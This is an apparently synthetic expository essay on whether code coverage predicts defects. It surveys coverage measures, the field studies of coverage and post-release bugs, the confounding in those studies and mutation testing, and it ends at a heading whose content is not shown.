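# Test coverage as a proxy for defect-free behaviour, in software and in learned systems

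## What coverage measures and what would make it a valid proxy

Test coverage is the percentage of a program's code, counted in lines or branches, that runs during its tests. Software teams rely on it partly because it is easy to measure, and partly because they cannot measure what they would rather know, which is how many of the program's faults their tests would catch. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) point out in *Coverage and Its Discontents* that the obvious way to find this number requires a list of all the faults, and anyone with that list would not need to test. Coverage can also be measured when every test passes, which is when a team most needs to know whether the program is sound or the tests are weak.

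Coverage measures testing, but many people also read high coverage as a sign that a program has few defects. Field studies have found at best a weak link between coverage and the defects reported after release. Researchers have since built similar measures for neural networks, automated driving and language models, and some propose them as evidence of safety. How far any of these measures can serve as evidence depends on what code coverage itself measures and what someone wants to conclude from it.

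### Faults, failures and oracles

The *Certified Tester Foundation Level* syllabus (2024) from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) describes how mistakes lead to failures. A person makes a mistake, which leaves a fault (also called a defect or bug) in the program. The fault may then cause a failure, in which the system visibly does something it should not. Some faults cause a failure every time they run, some only in particular circumstances, and some never. A fault is therefore a lasting property of the program, but failures also depend on how the program is used, so two programs with identical faults can collect very different numbers of defect reports if one has many more users.

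A test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the result, and a test suite is the whole set of tests. The check needs a test oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. A tester may take the oracle from a written specification or derive it from another source, such as an earlier version of the program. A tester needs neither to recognise a crash as a failure, since crashing is almost always incorrect behaviour. Where no automatic check exists, a person has to judge the output.

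An oracle can fail a test when the program behaves correctly, or pass it when the program doesn't. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) calls an oracle complete for a given test if it passes the test whenever the program behaves correctly, and sound if the program behaves correctly whenever the oracle passes the test. An oracle that passes every test is complete but useless. Soundness is harder to achieve because most oracles examine only some of a program's outputs and miss any fault that affects only the others.

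### Types of code coverage

Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that the tests run. If the tests run eight statements out of ten, coverage is 80%. Branch coverage is the share of the program's branches that the tests take, where a branch is one of the directions the program can go at a fork, such as the "yes" or "no" side of an "if".

Tests with full statement coverage can still miss a simple error. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for aviation software, gives an example with two instructions. If x is greater than 1 and y equals 0, the program divides z by x. If z then equals 2 or y is greater than 1, it adds 1 to z. The input x = 2, y = 0, z = 4 runs every statement. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first instruction, this input would have produced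 the same answer.

Stricter measures also account for the conditions within such decisions. A decision is the whole true-or-false expression at a fork, and its conditions are the simple parts joined by "and" or "or". Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own. The tutorial compares the measures on the decision (A or B). In the table below, TF means A is true and B is false.

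| Measure | What the tests must do | Tests that suffice for (A or B) | Wrong versions that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision coverage | Make the decision come out true once and false once | TF, FF | A alone, among others |
| Condition/decision coverage | Also make each condition true once and false once | TT, FF | A alone; B alone; A and B |
| MC/DC | Also show each condition changing the outcome by itself | TF, FT, FF | A or B but not both |
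| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination | TT, TF, FT, FF | None |

Even the MC/DC tests would miss an "exclusive or" written in place of "or". An "exclusive or" is false when both conditions are true, so only the input TT would reveal the mistake, and MC/DC does not require that input. Engineers accept this gap because closing it would take too many tests. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ for every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues report airborne code with more than 36 conditions in one expression. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while trying every combination needs about 69 billion, which would take roughly 22 years at 100 tests per second.

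A coverage percentage also depends on what the tool counts. A compiler turns each line of source code into several machine instructions, some of which may run only in certain cases. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate by the testing author Boris Beizer that a suite with 100% statement coverage of the source code might cover 75% or less of the compiled code.

### A fully covered function that fails

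A very short program is enough to separate coverage from correctness. This Python function returns the average of a list of numbers:

```python
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

Suppose the suite has one test, which calls the function on [2, 4] and checks that the answer is 3. The test passes. It runs the only statement in the function body, and the function has no branches, so statement and branch coverage are both 100%. The function still crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero.

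If the function's specification rules out empty lists, the fault behind the crash is in the code that passes one in. If the function should handle them, the fault is a missing case, which a coverage report cannot show because it only tracks code that exists. Adding that case improves the program but lowers its coverage under the old test. With an "if" that catches the empty list and returns a suitable value, the function has three statements and two branches. The old test runs two of the statements and one of the branches, so statement coverage drops to 67% and branch coverage to 50%.

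### What a test must do to expose a fault

A test exposes a fault only if four things happen in turn. The test has to reach the faulty code. Running that code has to disturb the program's internal state, for instance by leaving a wrong value in memory. The disturbance has to spread to the output, or to something else the test could examine. The oracle has to detect the disturbance there. In *Ripples of a Mutation*, Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) trace the first three steps to early work by Morell and by Offutt and colleagues, and the full sequence of reach, infect, propagate and reveal to Li and Offutt.

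Different faults in the averaging function would stop the test on [2, 4] at different steps:

- The function has a separate branch for lists of more than a hundred numbers, and the fault is in that branch. The test never reaches it.
- The function divides by 2 instead of by the length of the list. The test runs the faulty line, but the list has two members, so every value is right.
- The function adds 1 to the total by mistake and rounds the final result down. The total is 7 instead of 6, but 3.5 rounds down to 3 and the error disappears before the output.
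- The function returns 4, and the test checks only that the result is a number. The wrong answer arrives in plain view and the test passes.

The test passes in all four cases. Coverage falls short of 100% only in the case of the long-list branch.

Du and colleagues give a more realistic example of an error that nothing checks. A subscription program takes a month's fee of 10 from an account that holds 10 and marks the customer as an active member. They then insert a small error that makes the program cancel the membership when the balance is zero instead of when it is below zero. The test runs the altered line, and the membership flag is wrong from then until the test ends. But the test checks only the balance and whether the payment succeeded, and both are correct, so the test passes.

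The same thing can happen with serious faults. Heartbleed, a vulnerability in the OpenSSL encryption library that became public in 2014, came from a line that copied the number of bytes specified in an incoming message without checking that the message contained that many. An attacker could specify too many and receive whatever lay next to the message in memory, possibly including passwords and private keys. Groce and colleagues note that ordinary tests could run this line any number of times without exposing the fault, and that suites able to catch it would probably have the same statement and branch coverage as suites that could not. Tools that flag invalid memory reads were also liable to miss this one, because the way OpenSSL managed its memory made the read look valid.

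Coverage therefore measures only reach, not the other three steps. Deleting the check from the averaging test leaves coverage at 100%, even though the test can then detect only a crash. MC/DC is a partial exception because it requires inputs on which each condition affects the outcome of its decision. This forces some variety in the program's internal states, but the difference need not affect the output, and MC/DC doesn't include an oracle. In aviation, the surrounding process provides the oracle. Under the guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues quote, code counts as exercised only if someone has also compared its behaviour with the requirements. The same MC/DC figure is weaker evidence when a project skips this comparison.

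### Four uses of a coverage number

Coverage records only what the tests reach, so it is a useful proxy only if reach is regularly connected to quality. How close that connection must be depends on how people use the number. Meneely, Smith and Williams (2010), in *Software Metrics Validation Criteria*, reviewed decades of debate over what makes a software metric valid and concluded that researchers should choose criteria that fit the metric's intended use. They also separate internal attributes, such as the size of the code, from external ones that depend on how the system behaves, such as reliability. Coverage is an internal attribute, and using it as a proxy assumes that it varies with an external one.

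Finding untested code is the least demanding use of coverage. A test cannot expose a fault in code it never runs, whatever the correlation between coverage and defects. In Apple's iOS, a duplicated "goto fail" line made the program skip a step in verifying a server's identity. No test could have executed the call to that step, so a coverage report would have marked the call as never run. Groce and colleagues doubt that this would have been enough, because a team that tested the verification step separately could have dismissed the gap. The relevant evidence is how often faults that escape testing lie in code that no test ran. If they seldom do, the team has wasted some effort on extra tests, but nobody has drawn a false conclusion about the program.

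Ranking test suites or systems requires a correlation. One common measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of suites that coverage puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. If there are no ties, the share in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.3 therefore means that coverage picks the better suite in 65% of pairs and the worse one in 35%, close to the two-to-one odds that Groce and colleagues describe as moderate correlation. At a τ of 0.1, the split is 55 to 45, which might help in comparing averages over hundreds of suites but is nearly useless for choosing between two.

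A fair comparison also has to separate the effect of coverage from that of suite size, since larger suites tend to cover more code and catch more faults. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) raise this problem about several earlier studies. Staats and colleagues add that comparing coverage measures makes sense only if the oracle stays the same. Ranking whole systems by coverage is harder still, because coverage must correlate with defects that appear in use across different programs, after allowing for each program's size and how heavily it is used. Finding which of two suites catches more faults in one program does not establish that correlation.

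The reason for the correlation matters little for ranking. Careful teams may write both better programs and tests that cover more code, and high coverage would then be a sign of a careful team even if it did not cause the programs to be better. Groce and colleagues allow for this in their Weak Coverage Hypothesis, under which coverage and fault detection may both result from a deeper difference in how people produced the tests.

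A common cause of this kind makes coverage an invalid proxy once coverage becomes a target. A manager who demands 90% coverage assumes that raising the number will improve the software, which an observed correlation cannot establish, however strong. The relevant evidence would come from comparing teams that raised their coverage because someone required it with similar teams that did not. Teams can meet such a requirement with tests that run code but check nothing. Even diligent testers may go wrong if they start from the code, because they tend to take its output as the expected answer and cannot find unimplemented requirements by reading it. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore want testers to derive tests from the requirements, then measure coverage to find what those tests left out. Groce and colleagues give similar advice and warn against "testing to the test", even if coverage turns out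 to correlate well with fault detection.

Certifying that testing is sufficient requires stronger evidence than other uses of coverage, because it is a claim about an absolute level of reliability. Groce and colleagues suggest that a moderate correlation would justify using coverage even to decide when to stop testing. That seems too generous, since even a perfect correlation would only rank systems and leave open whether the best one fails too often for its purpose. A certifier needs to know how often systems that passed the coverage threshold later failed under the conditions in which people will use the new system. *Methodology For Validating Software Metrics* lists discriminative power and predictability as criteria separate from association. Certification depends on both, because the threshold has to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones and keep doing so for systems outside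 the original sample.

The ISTQB syllabus states that testing can show that defects are present and can lower the probability that some remain undiscovered, but cannot prove that there are none. Aviation certification rules nevertheless require MC/DC for the most critical software. Hayhurst and colleagues explain the reliance on structural coverage partly by the lack of an alternative, since the statistical quality control used for physical devices does not carry over to software. The lack of an alternative is a reason to require coverage along with other evidence, but meeting the requirement does not establish the software's failure rate.

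### Neural networks in brief

All of this assumes a program whose behaviour someone wrote down line by line. An artificial neural network works differently. It consists of many small units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the unit's activation for that input, and it feeds into the next layer. A common choice of function keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero, so that a unit with two inputs computes

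activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

With both weights at 0.5 and the constant b at 0, this unit is meant to average two numbers. For 2 and 4 it returns 3. For −2 and −4 the weighted sum is −3, but the unit wrongly returns 0.

A training procedure sets the weights using examples that developers supply, here pairs of numbers with their averages. It starts from arbitrary weights, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. If all the examples were positive, the procedure could arrive at weights of 0.5 and an error of zero without revealing the problem with negative numbers. Large language models learn in broadly the same way, but with billions of weights and a much harder task, such as predicting the next piece of a text.

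Code coverage measures little in such a system. The code that runs a network is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, and a single input may execute nearly all of it. The network's response to that input depends on its weights, which can be flawed even if every line of code is correct. Researchers have proposed counting units instead, as in neuron coverage, the share of units whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. With a threshold of zero, the pair 2 and 4 is enough to give the one-unit network described above 100% neuron coverage.

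## Field studies of coverage and defects found after release

For conventional software, researchers can compare coverage with the problems found after release. They run a released version's own tests, record which code the tests execute, and then search bug trackers, code repositories or crash reports for later problems. If high coverage is a sign of good software, the well-covered parts should have fewer problems.

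The studies reach different conclusions, partly because they measure different things. Some compare whole projects, while others compare files or single methods. (In Java, a method is a named piece of code that does one job, like the averaging function above.) Most count fixes, because a fix leaves a record of the lines changed and often of the bug report that prompted the change. Faults that nobody reported or repaired are missing from the data.

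### Correlations across projects and files

Kochhar, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Code coverage and postrelease defects*, examined 100 open-source Java projects of at least 5,000 lines each. For each project, they chose a release at least six months old, ran its tests, and counted the bugs reported against it that developers had resolved. Their coverage figure, which combines line and branch coverage, averaged 38%. Only eight projects exceeded 75%, so the study provides little evidence about very high coverage.

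They measured the relationship mainly with Spearman's ρ, which ranks the projects on each measure and compares the rankings. A ρ of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means no tendency either way. Between coverage and the number of bugs, ρ was −0.059. If there were no relationship, chance would produce a figure at least that far from zero in about 56% of samples. With only 100 projects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.14, so a modest relationship in either direction would also fit the data. Between coverage and bugs per line of code, ρ was 0.157, which would mean slightly more bugs per line in better-covered projects, but chance could easily explain that too.

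The same study found a much stronger result when Kochhar and colleagues divided each project's coverage by its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code. They reasoned that covering 40% of a complicated project takes more work than covering 40% of a simple one. The correlation between this adjusted coverage and the number of bugs was −0.359, and one that strong would occur by chance in only about 2 samples in 10,000.

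The trouble is that total complexity grows with the size of the project. Two projects might both have 40% coverage, one with a complexity of 2,000 and the other 20,000. After the division, the smaller project scores ten times as high. It will probably also have fewer bugs, simply because it has less code. The adjusted figure is therefore largely a measure of how small a project is. Coverage itself also tends to be lower in larger projects, as the study's averages show:

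| Lines of code | Projects | Average bugs | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 13 | 5.8 | 41% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 36 | 14.3 | 44% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | 24 | 17.0 | 35% |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 13 | 44.6 | 33% |
| Over 100,000 | 14 | 49.4 | 27% |

When Kochhar and colleagues compared only projects of similar size, the correlation nearly vanished. It was −0.143 among small projects, −0.039 among medium ones and −0.020 among large ones, and none of these differed significantly from zero. When they also divided the number of bugs by lines of code, the correlation became positive, at 0.175. The original correlation of −0.359 is therefore mostly an effect of project size and is not good evidence for the value of coverage.

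They also compared 33,798 individual files and found a ρ of −0.023. With so many files, even this tiny correlation is statistically significant, which means only that it is unlikely to be exactly zero. Two standard predictors of defects, the number of lines in a file and the number of recent changes to it, also correlated only weakly with its bugs (0.105 and 0.141).

Missing data may be part of the reason. The researchers could assign a bug to a file only if the description of a fix named the bug, and developers did not always name it. The 100 projects had 2,266 bugs, but the file data contain only 841, even counting a bug once for each file in which it was fixed. Well over half the bugs are therefore missing. Many files with no recorded bugs probably had some, which would pull any real correlation towards zero.

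Comparisons within a single product are more even because one organisation wrote and tested all the code. In *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality*, Gren and Antinyan (2017) studied a telecommunications product of more than two million lines, built by about 150 engineers. They looked at unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, and at the defects later found in each file over about a year. Later rounds of testing revealed some of these defects and customers trying early releases reported others, so not all of them are post-release defects.

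Gren and Antinyan used only the 680 files whose coverage was either 0% or 100% throughout, because 50% coverage leaves 500 untested lines in a file of 1,000 lines but only 50 in a file of 100. The correlation with defects was −0.17 for statement coverage and −0.19 for branch coverage. They squared these figures, concluded that coverage explains only 3% to 4% of the variation in defects, and called the supposed causal link between unit tests and quality dubious.

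File size can still affect the comparison when partly covered files are left out. A file of 1,000 lines with no coverage has ten times as much untested code as one of 100 lines. Small files are also easier to cover completely, so the fully covered group may have had fewer defects simply because its files were smaller. Gren and Antinyan assumed that size and complexity were evenly spread because the two groups had similar numbers of files, but groups with similar numbers of files can still differ in both. In three meetings with 10 to 14 of the product's designers, they found no sign that the designers chose what to test by its size, complexity or likelihood of error. This makes selective testing less likely, though measuring the files would have been better evidence.

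Antinyan also worked with Derehag, Sandberg and Staron on a related study at Ericsson, *Mythical Unit Test Coverage* (2018). According to the summary in *Does Unit-Tested Code Crash?* (Chioteli, Batas and Spinellis, 2020), defects fell only negligibly as coverage rose, and the researchers concluded that unit test coverage is not a useful measure of how effective the tests are.

### Crash reports from Eclipse

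Bug trackers miss the problems that users never report. Chioteli and colleagues partly avoided this by using automatic crash reports from Eclipse, a widely used program for writing software. Eclipse had collected about two million reports over nine months in 2016, and the researchers used the 126,026 from one popular release. Each report contains a stack trace, which lists the methods running at the time of the crash, with the most recent at the top.

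The researchers counted a method as crashed if it appeared at the top of at least one trace. They counted it as tested if its part of the program had its own test file and the tests ran more than 98.3% of its lines. Of the 589 tested methods, 67 (11.4%) had crashed, compared with 1,099 (12.3%) of the 8,934 others. The odds ratio, which is the odds of a crash for tested methods divided by the odds for the others, was 0.915, where 1 would mean no difference. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the same counts runs from about 0.70 to 1.19, so the data are consistent with anything from a 30% reduction in the odds of crashing to a 19% increase.

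A more serious limitation is that the comparison included only methods that had appeared among the first ten entries of a crash trace. The sample contained 9,523 of the 216,392 methods in Eclipse. If tests had kept a method out of every crash, that method could not have entered the sample, so the comparison would miss this benefit of testing. The odds ratio shows only whether tested methods that appear in crash traces are at the top less often than untested ones.

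The study's other counts allow a rough comparison across all of Eclipse, using a looser definition that counts a method as covered if the tests ran any part of it. Of the 71,238 methods covered in this sense, 8.5% appeared among the first ten entries of a crash trace, compared with 2.4% of the remaining 145,154. Covered methods were thus about 3.5 times as likely to appear there.

The association between tests and crashes probably arises because tests and users both run the central parts of Eclipse far more than the obscure ones, and code that runs often has more chances to appear in a crash trace. Code can appear in a trace without being at fault. One method that launches other tasks appeared in 4,293 traces, apparently because it was running when something else went wrong.

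Chioteli and colleagues also read the code of the 67 methods that had crashed despite thorough coverage. Some had stopped the program on purpose after detecting a problem, and some only reported failures that began elsewhere. Others had real faults, including one method that crashed when its input was missing. Several tests had run that method, but none had left the input out.

### Fewer fixes in covered code

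The largest set of fixes comes from SAP HANA, a commercial database system of several million lines. Bach, Andrzejak and colleagues (2017) studied these fixes in *The Impact of Coverage on Bug Density*, borrowing their basic method from *Can Testedness be Effectively Measured?* (Ahmed, Gopinath and colleagues, 2016). They compared the share of fixes in covered code with the share of code that was covered, rather than correlating two measures. If coverage is unrelated to defects, a program whose tests cover 70% of its lines should have about 70% of its fixes in covered code. A smaller share would suggest that covered code has fewer defects.

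SAP's engineers measured coverage 72 times between May 2016 and April 2017, about every five days. Bach and colleagues matched each of 16,215 bug fixes to the coverage at the time, before anyone had added tests for that bug. In 70 of the 72 periods, covered code received a smaller share of the fixes than its share of the lines.

The researchers counted a fix as covered if the tests had run any one of the passages of code it changed, and an average fix changed 23 separate passages. They also counted every unclear case as covered. Both choices inflate the number of fixes in covered code, so the true difference may well be larger than the one they found.

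The size of the reduction is harder to determine because SAP keeps its coverage figures confidential. About 62% of the fixes counted as covered, including the unclear cases, so average coverage must have been somewhat above 62%. Covered code would have had about 12% fewer fixes per line than uncovered code if average coverage was 65%, about 30% fewer if it was 70%, and close to 60% fewer if it was 80%. Bach and colleagues describe the reduction in each period as not large, which suggests it was towards the lower end of this range.

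The consistency over 72 periods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because consecutive periods share nearly all their code. An unusually faulty uncovered part of the database would have affected many periods in a row. A test that compares the expected and observed numbers within each period gives an extremely small p-value. A second test, which doesn't pair the numbers by period, gives a p-value of 0.063. Bach and colleagues count this as support too, although it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The paired test is more suitable here, since both numbers come from the same period.

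The study also includes defects found before release. It counts any defect found after a developer merged the code into the shared version, whether by further automatic tests, by SAP's own staff using the database, or by customers. The results therefore show where defects remained after the early checks, which is related to, but not the same as, what customers experienced.

Bach and colleagues give a plausible explanation that does not depend on tests removing defects. Some code, such as the code that runs when a computer has no memory left, is both hard to test and easy to get wrong. It would remain uncovered and have more defects even if the tests removed none. Bach and colleagues still conclude that setting and reaching coverage goals improves quality, but the data better support their statement that they cannot confirm causation.

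### Adjusting for size and change

To separate coverage from other influences, Mockus, Nagappan and Dinh-Trong (2009), in *Test coverage and post-verification defects*, compared otherwise similar files or components in two very different industrial products. Kochhar and colleagues identify these as Microsoft's Windows Vista and a call-centre reporting system from Avaya. In both products, higher coverage was associated with fewer problems in the field once the researchers had adjusted for the number of changes made before release. Code complexity, developers' experience, the type of function and the use of remote teams were related to both coverage and quality, but coverage still had an effect after the researchers accounted for them.

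Later papers describe this result in conflicting ways. Gren and Antinyan cite it as finding no correlation or a very weak one, while Bach and colleagues cite it as support for coverage. Kochhar and colleagues call it inconclusive in one place and say in another that higher coverage reduced field problems. They also report that coverage had a small negative correlation with defects at Avaya and a positive one at Microsoft, which probably explains the confusion. "Inconclusive" is a fair description of these simple correlations, but the study's main finding is that both products had fewer problems where coverage was higher, after the adjustment.

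The adjustment could make this much difference because frequently changed code tends to have more defects. If developers also test that code more, well-covered code will look worse than it is unless it is compared with code that has changed equally often.

Mockus and colleagues also found that testing effort rose exponentially with coverage. Bach and colleagues reported that each further increase in coverage brought a proportional reduction in defects. Even if higher coverage does reduce defects, the last few percentage points may take far more effort than they are worth.

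Nagappan, who took part in both the Mockus and the Kochhar studies, has explained why coverage alone predicts failures poorly. *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths* (Chang, 2009) reports his example of a program in which tests cover 99% of the code but customers mostly use the other 1%. Nagappan also pointed out that complex code is harder to test, and recommended putting extra coverage there first. He claimed that coverage is not the best predictor, which is compatible with its having some effect.

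A comparison of failure predictors for Windows, published by O'Reilly, included a model based on test coverage. Of the components this model flagged as likely to fail, 83.8% did fail, but it found only 54.4% of all the failing components. The corresponding figures for a model based on the structure of the organisation that wrote the code were 86.2% and 84.0%. These figures do not show whether low coverage predicted failure, because a model can use a correlation in either direction, and in the Microsoft data the simple correlation between coverage and failures was positive.

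Kochhar and colleagues similarly adjusted their file data for complexity, recent changes and the number of other classes each file used. Each additional percentage point of branch coverage was then associated with about 0.3% fewer bugs. They call this effect very small, which is true for a single point, but it adds up to about 26% fewer bugs between no coverage and full coverage. The uncertainty is large, with a plausible range of roughly 8% to 40%, but a reduction of a quarter would matter to most software teams.

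Pecorelli, Palomba and De Lucia (2021) made the most extensive adjustment for other factors, in *The Relation of Test-Related Factors to Software Quality*, a study of eight Apache Commons Java libraries. They searched research papers and practitioners' writing for features of tests that people had linked to defects, and found 14, including coverage, the number of checks per line of test code, and several signs of poor test design. Their statistical models combined these with features of the program itself. Most of the test features had no direct relation to defects, and coverage had only a marginal one. Code size and the number of changes before release mattered more.

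In one field study, tests covered 98% of the lines in a class called SparseGradient, and the class had no defects in the following release. Nobody changed the class between the two releases, so the absence of defects may not be due to the testing.

The example also shows a weakness in how they counted defects. They traced each fix back to the change that introduced the fault and counted only faults introduced after the chosen release. This leaves out faults already in the code at release, which earlier tests had the best chance of removing. A class that nobody changes after release has a count of zero, however many old faults it contains. The study is therefore better evidence about whether good tests protect code during later changes than about whether they made the released version sound.

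### What observation cannot settle

In all of these studies, developers rather than researchers chose which code to test, and their reasons may be related to how many defects the code would have had anyway.

One likely reason, which Chioteli and colleagues suggest, is that developers add tests mainly to complex code where they expect faults. This could hide a large benefit from testing. Suppose a program has 500 risky files and 500 routine ones, and that without tests, 20% of the risky files and 2% of the routine ones would have a defect after release. Tests halve both rates, and developers cover 400 of the risky files and 100 of the routine ones. Defects would then appear in 8.2% of the tested files and 5.6% of the untested ones.

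| | Risky files with defects | Routine files with defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 40 of 400 | 1 of 100 | 41 of 500 (8.2%) |
| Uncovered | 20 of 100 | 8 of 400 | 28 of 500 (5.6%) |

The covered files look worse, even though covering any file would halve its chance of a defect. A researcher who knew which files were risky would find the benefit by comparing covered and uncovered files of similar risk. In practice, researchers have to estimate risk from measures such as size, complexity and number of changes, and developers may know things about their code that these measures miss.

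Field data also leave out the defects that tests have already removed. If testers found ten defects in one file and none in another, and each file then had one defect after release, the post-release counts would not show that testing had improved the first file. Chioteli and colleagues raise this possibility for Eclipse, since they studied a mature release that had been through several rounds of testing.

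*An Empirical Evaluation of System and Regression Testing* (Gittens, Lutfiyya and colleagues, 2002) reports that customers of an IBM product tended to find more defects in the modules where testers had also found more, with a correlation of 0.38. The researchers had expected the opposite. Presumably those modules had more faults to begin with or were larger.

In the same study, defects found by customers rose with coverage until it reached about 61% to 70%, then fell. Gittens and colleagues took this as a sign that testing is effective only above a critical level. But they totalled the defects in each coverage band without dividing by the number of modules or the amount of code. One band contained only three modules, and modules ranged from 11 lines to 7,700. The peak could have occurred only because more code happened to fall into that band.

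How often code is used also distorts defect counts. A fault isn't reported until someone runs the code, so rarely used code can look better than it is. If developers also leave that code untested because few people use it, uncovered code will have few reported defects, and coverage will appear not to help. The crash traces from Eclipse show how strong this effect can be.

Careful teams and hard-to-test code have the opposite effect, making coverage look more useful than it is. Ahmed and colleagues argue that comparing parts of the same program removes another distortion, the effect of test suite size, because a large suite cannot by itself give covered statements fewer faults than uncovered ones. They are right about suite size, but the parts can still differ in how difficult they are, how they are used and who wrote them.

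Statistical adjustment can introduce new errors. When a test finds a fault before release, a developer changes the code to repair it. Some of the changes that researchers adjust for are therefore results of testing, and adjusting for them may remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. An adjusted figure is usually better evidence than a simple correlation, but it depends on assumptions that researchers cannot check using the data.

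### What a weak correlation means

Even without these distortions, the correlation between coverage and defects can be close to zero when covered and uncovered files have very different defect rates. Suppose a program has 10,000 files and tests cover half of them. After release, 4% of the covered files (200) and 8% of the uncovered ones (400) turn out to have defects. The covered files have half the defect rate, but the correlation is only about −0.08.

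The reason is that defects are rare. Most files in both groups are clean, so knowing whether tests cover a file says little about whether that particular file has a defect. For two yes-or-no measures, the correlation is

r = (p₁ − p₂) × √(c(1 − c)) / √(p(1 − p)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of covered and uncovered files with defects, c is the share of files that are covered, and p is the share of all files with defects. In this case, r = (0.04 − 0.08) × 0.5 / √(0.06 × 0.94) = −0.084. The squared correlation is 0.007, so coverage "explains" less than 1% of the variation in defects while the defect rate differs by a factor of two.

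The same halving gives very different correlations if defects are more or less common:

| Covered files with defects | Uncovered files with defects | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.8% | −0.03 |
| 4% | 8% | −0.08 |
| 40% | 80% | −0.41 |

If none of the covered files had a defect and 8% of the uncovered ones still did, the correlation would be only −0.20. The usual labels for correlations, under which any magnitude below 0.1 counts as no correlation, are therefore misleading for rare events.

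The data of Kochhar and colleagues are close to this example. Despite the correlation of −0.023, files with less than 30% coverage had an average of 0.029 bugs, while those with at least 80% had 0.013. The better-covered files were somewhat shorter, but the figures per thousand lines were still 0.27 and 0.14. The summary that coverage has no correlation with bugs at file level is correct by the usual labels, but it leaves out this difference of about a factor of two.

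Ahmed and colleagues found the same pattern in 49 other Java projects. They measured coverage on 1 December 2014 and counted later bug fixes in proportion to the amount of code. For methods, the correlation was −0.14, but methods that the tests had run at all averaged 0.40 fixes, against 0.87 for methods they had not run. For single statements, the correlation was −0.11 and the averages were 0.68 and 1.20. The difference did not hold for classes, which counted as covered if the tests ran even one statement. The program that separated bug fixes from other code changes recognised only 43% of the fixes in trials, so the exact averages are uncertain.

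The −0.17 that Gren and Antinyan report may also reflect a larger difference between covered and uncovered files than they suggest. It is a rank-biserial correlation, which is normally calculated from pairs of one covered and one uncovered file. By that definition, the share of pairs in which the uncovered file had more defects was 17 percentage points higher than the share in which the covered file did. In the example of 10,000 files, the same measure would be only −0.04. A rank-biserial correlation also cannot be squared to give a share of the variation. If they calculated it in the normal way, the two groups differed considerably, although file size might explain the difference.

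Even if covered files had half the defect rate of uncovered ones, coverage would not be a good guide to whether any one file has a defect. In the example, 92% of the uncovered files have no defect, so a developer who distrusted every uncovered file would usually be wrong. A third of the defective files are covered, and a coverage report would not flag them. At SAP, more than half of all fixes were in code that the tests had already run. Someone who wants to certify software needs to know whether a 4% defect rate in covered files is low enough, and cannot learn that from the correlation or the ratio between the groups.

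The difference between 200 and 400 defective files could be worth a great deal to a company deciding how much to test. Its value depends on whether covering the other 5,000 files would also bring their defect rate down to 4%. A correlation can't show whether it would, however strong it is, because the gap might come entirely from which files the developers chose to test. Similarly, a correlation of zero would not show that the tests were useless. In the earlier example, tests removed half the defects in the risky files, but those files still had more defects than the routine ones.

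## Experiments with seeded and known faults

Experiments on programs with known faults can separate the effect of tests from the developers' reasons for writing them, which field studies cannot fully do. Researchers run many test suites on one program and record which faults each suite detects. Because the program and its authors stay the same, any difference in detection comes from the tests. These experiments measure how good a test suite is, but not how many defects remain in the program.

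### Mutation testing

Well-documented real faults are scarce, so most researchers plant their own. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program and inserts one small error into each, such as a reversed condition, a changed constant or a deleted method call. Each faulty copy is called a mutant. The tool then runs the test suite on every mutant. If a test that passed on the original program fails on the mutant, the suite has "killed" that mutant. Otherwise, the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

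The averaging function from the first section, `sum(xs) / len(xs)`, had a single test, which checked that the average of 2 and 4 is 3. Here is how that test would perform on four possible mutants:

| Mutant | Result for [2, 4] | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `sum(xs) * len(xs)` | 12 | Killed |
| `sum(xs) - len(xs)` | 4 | Killed |
| `sum(xs)` | 6 | Killed |
| `sum(xs) / 2` | 3 | Survives |

The test has 100% coverage but a mutation score of 75%. Adding a second test, on [1, 2, 6], would kill the surviving mutant, which returns 4.5 for that input instead of 3. The mutation score would rise to 100%, and coverage would not change. Deleting the checks from both tests would cut the mutation score to zero, because none of these mutants crashes. Unlike coverage, the mutation score therefore depends on whether an error spreads to the output and the oracle detects it. But even a perfect score would not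 reveal the crash on an empty list, because mutation, like coverage, applies only to existing code.

No test can kill a mutant that behaves exactly like the original. Suppose a loop counts up from 0 by one and stops when the counter equals 10. A mutant that stops when the counter is at least 10 will always give the same results. No tool can identify every such "equivalent" mutant, and checking thousands of surviving mutants by hand takes too long, so researchers have to make assumptions about which ones to exclude.

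Mutants are useful only if suites that kill them also find real faults. Ahmed and colleagues summarise the main evidence, an experiment by Just and colleagues on 357 real faults in five Java projects. When a suite gained a test that detected a real fault, its mutation score rose in 73% of cases, its branch coverage in 50% and its statement coverage in only 30%. In the other 70% or so, the new test ran only statements that the suite already covered. Mutants are an imperfect substitute for real faults, but mutation score was more sensitive than coverage to the tests that detected them.

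### Two studies that seem to disagree

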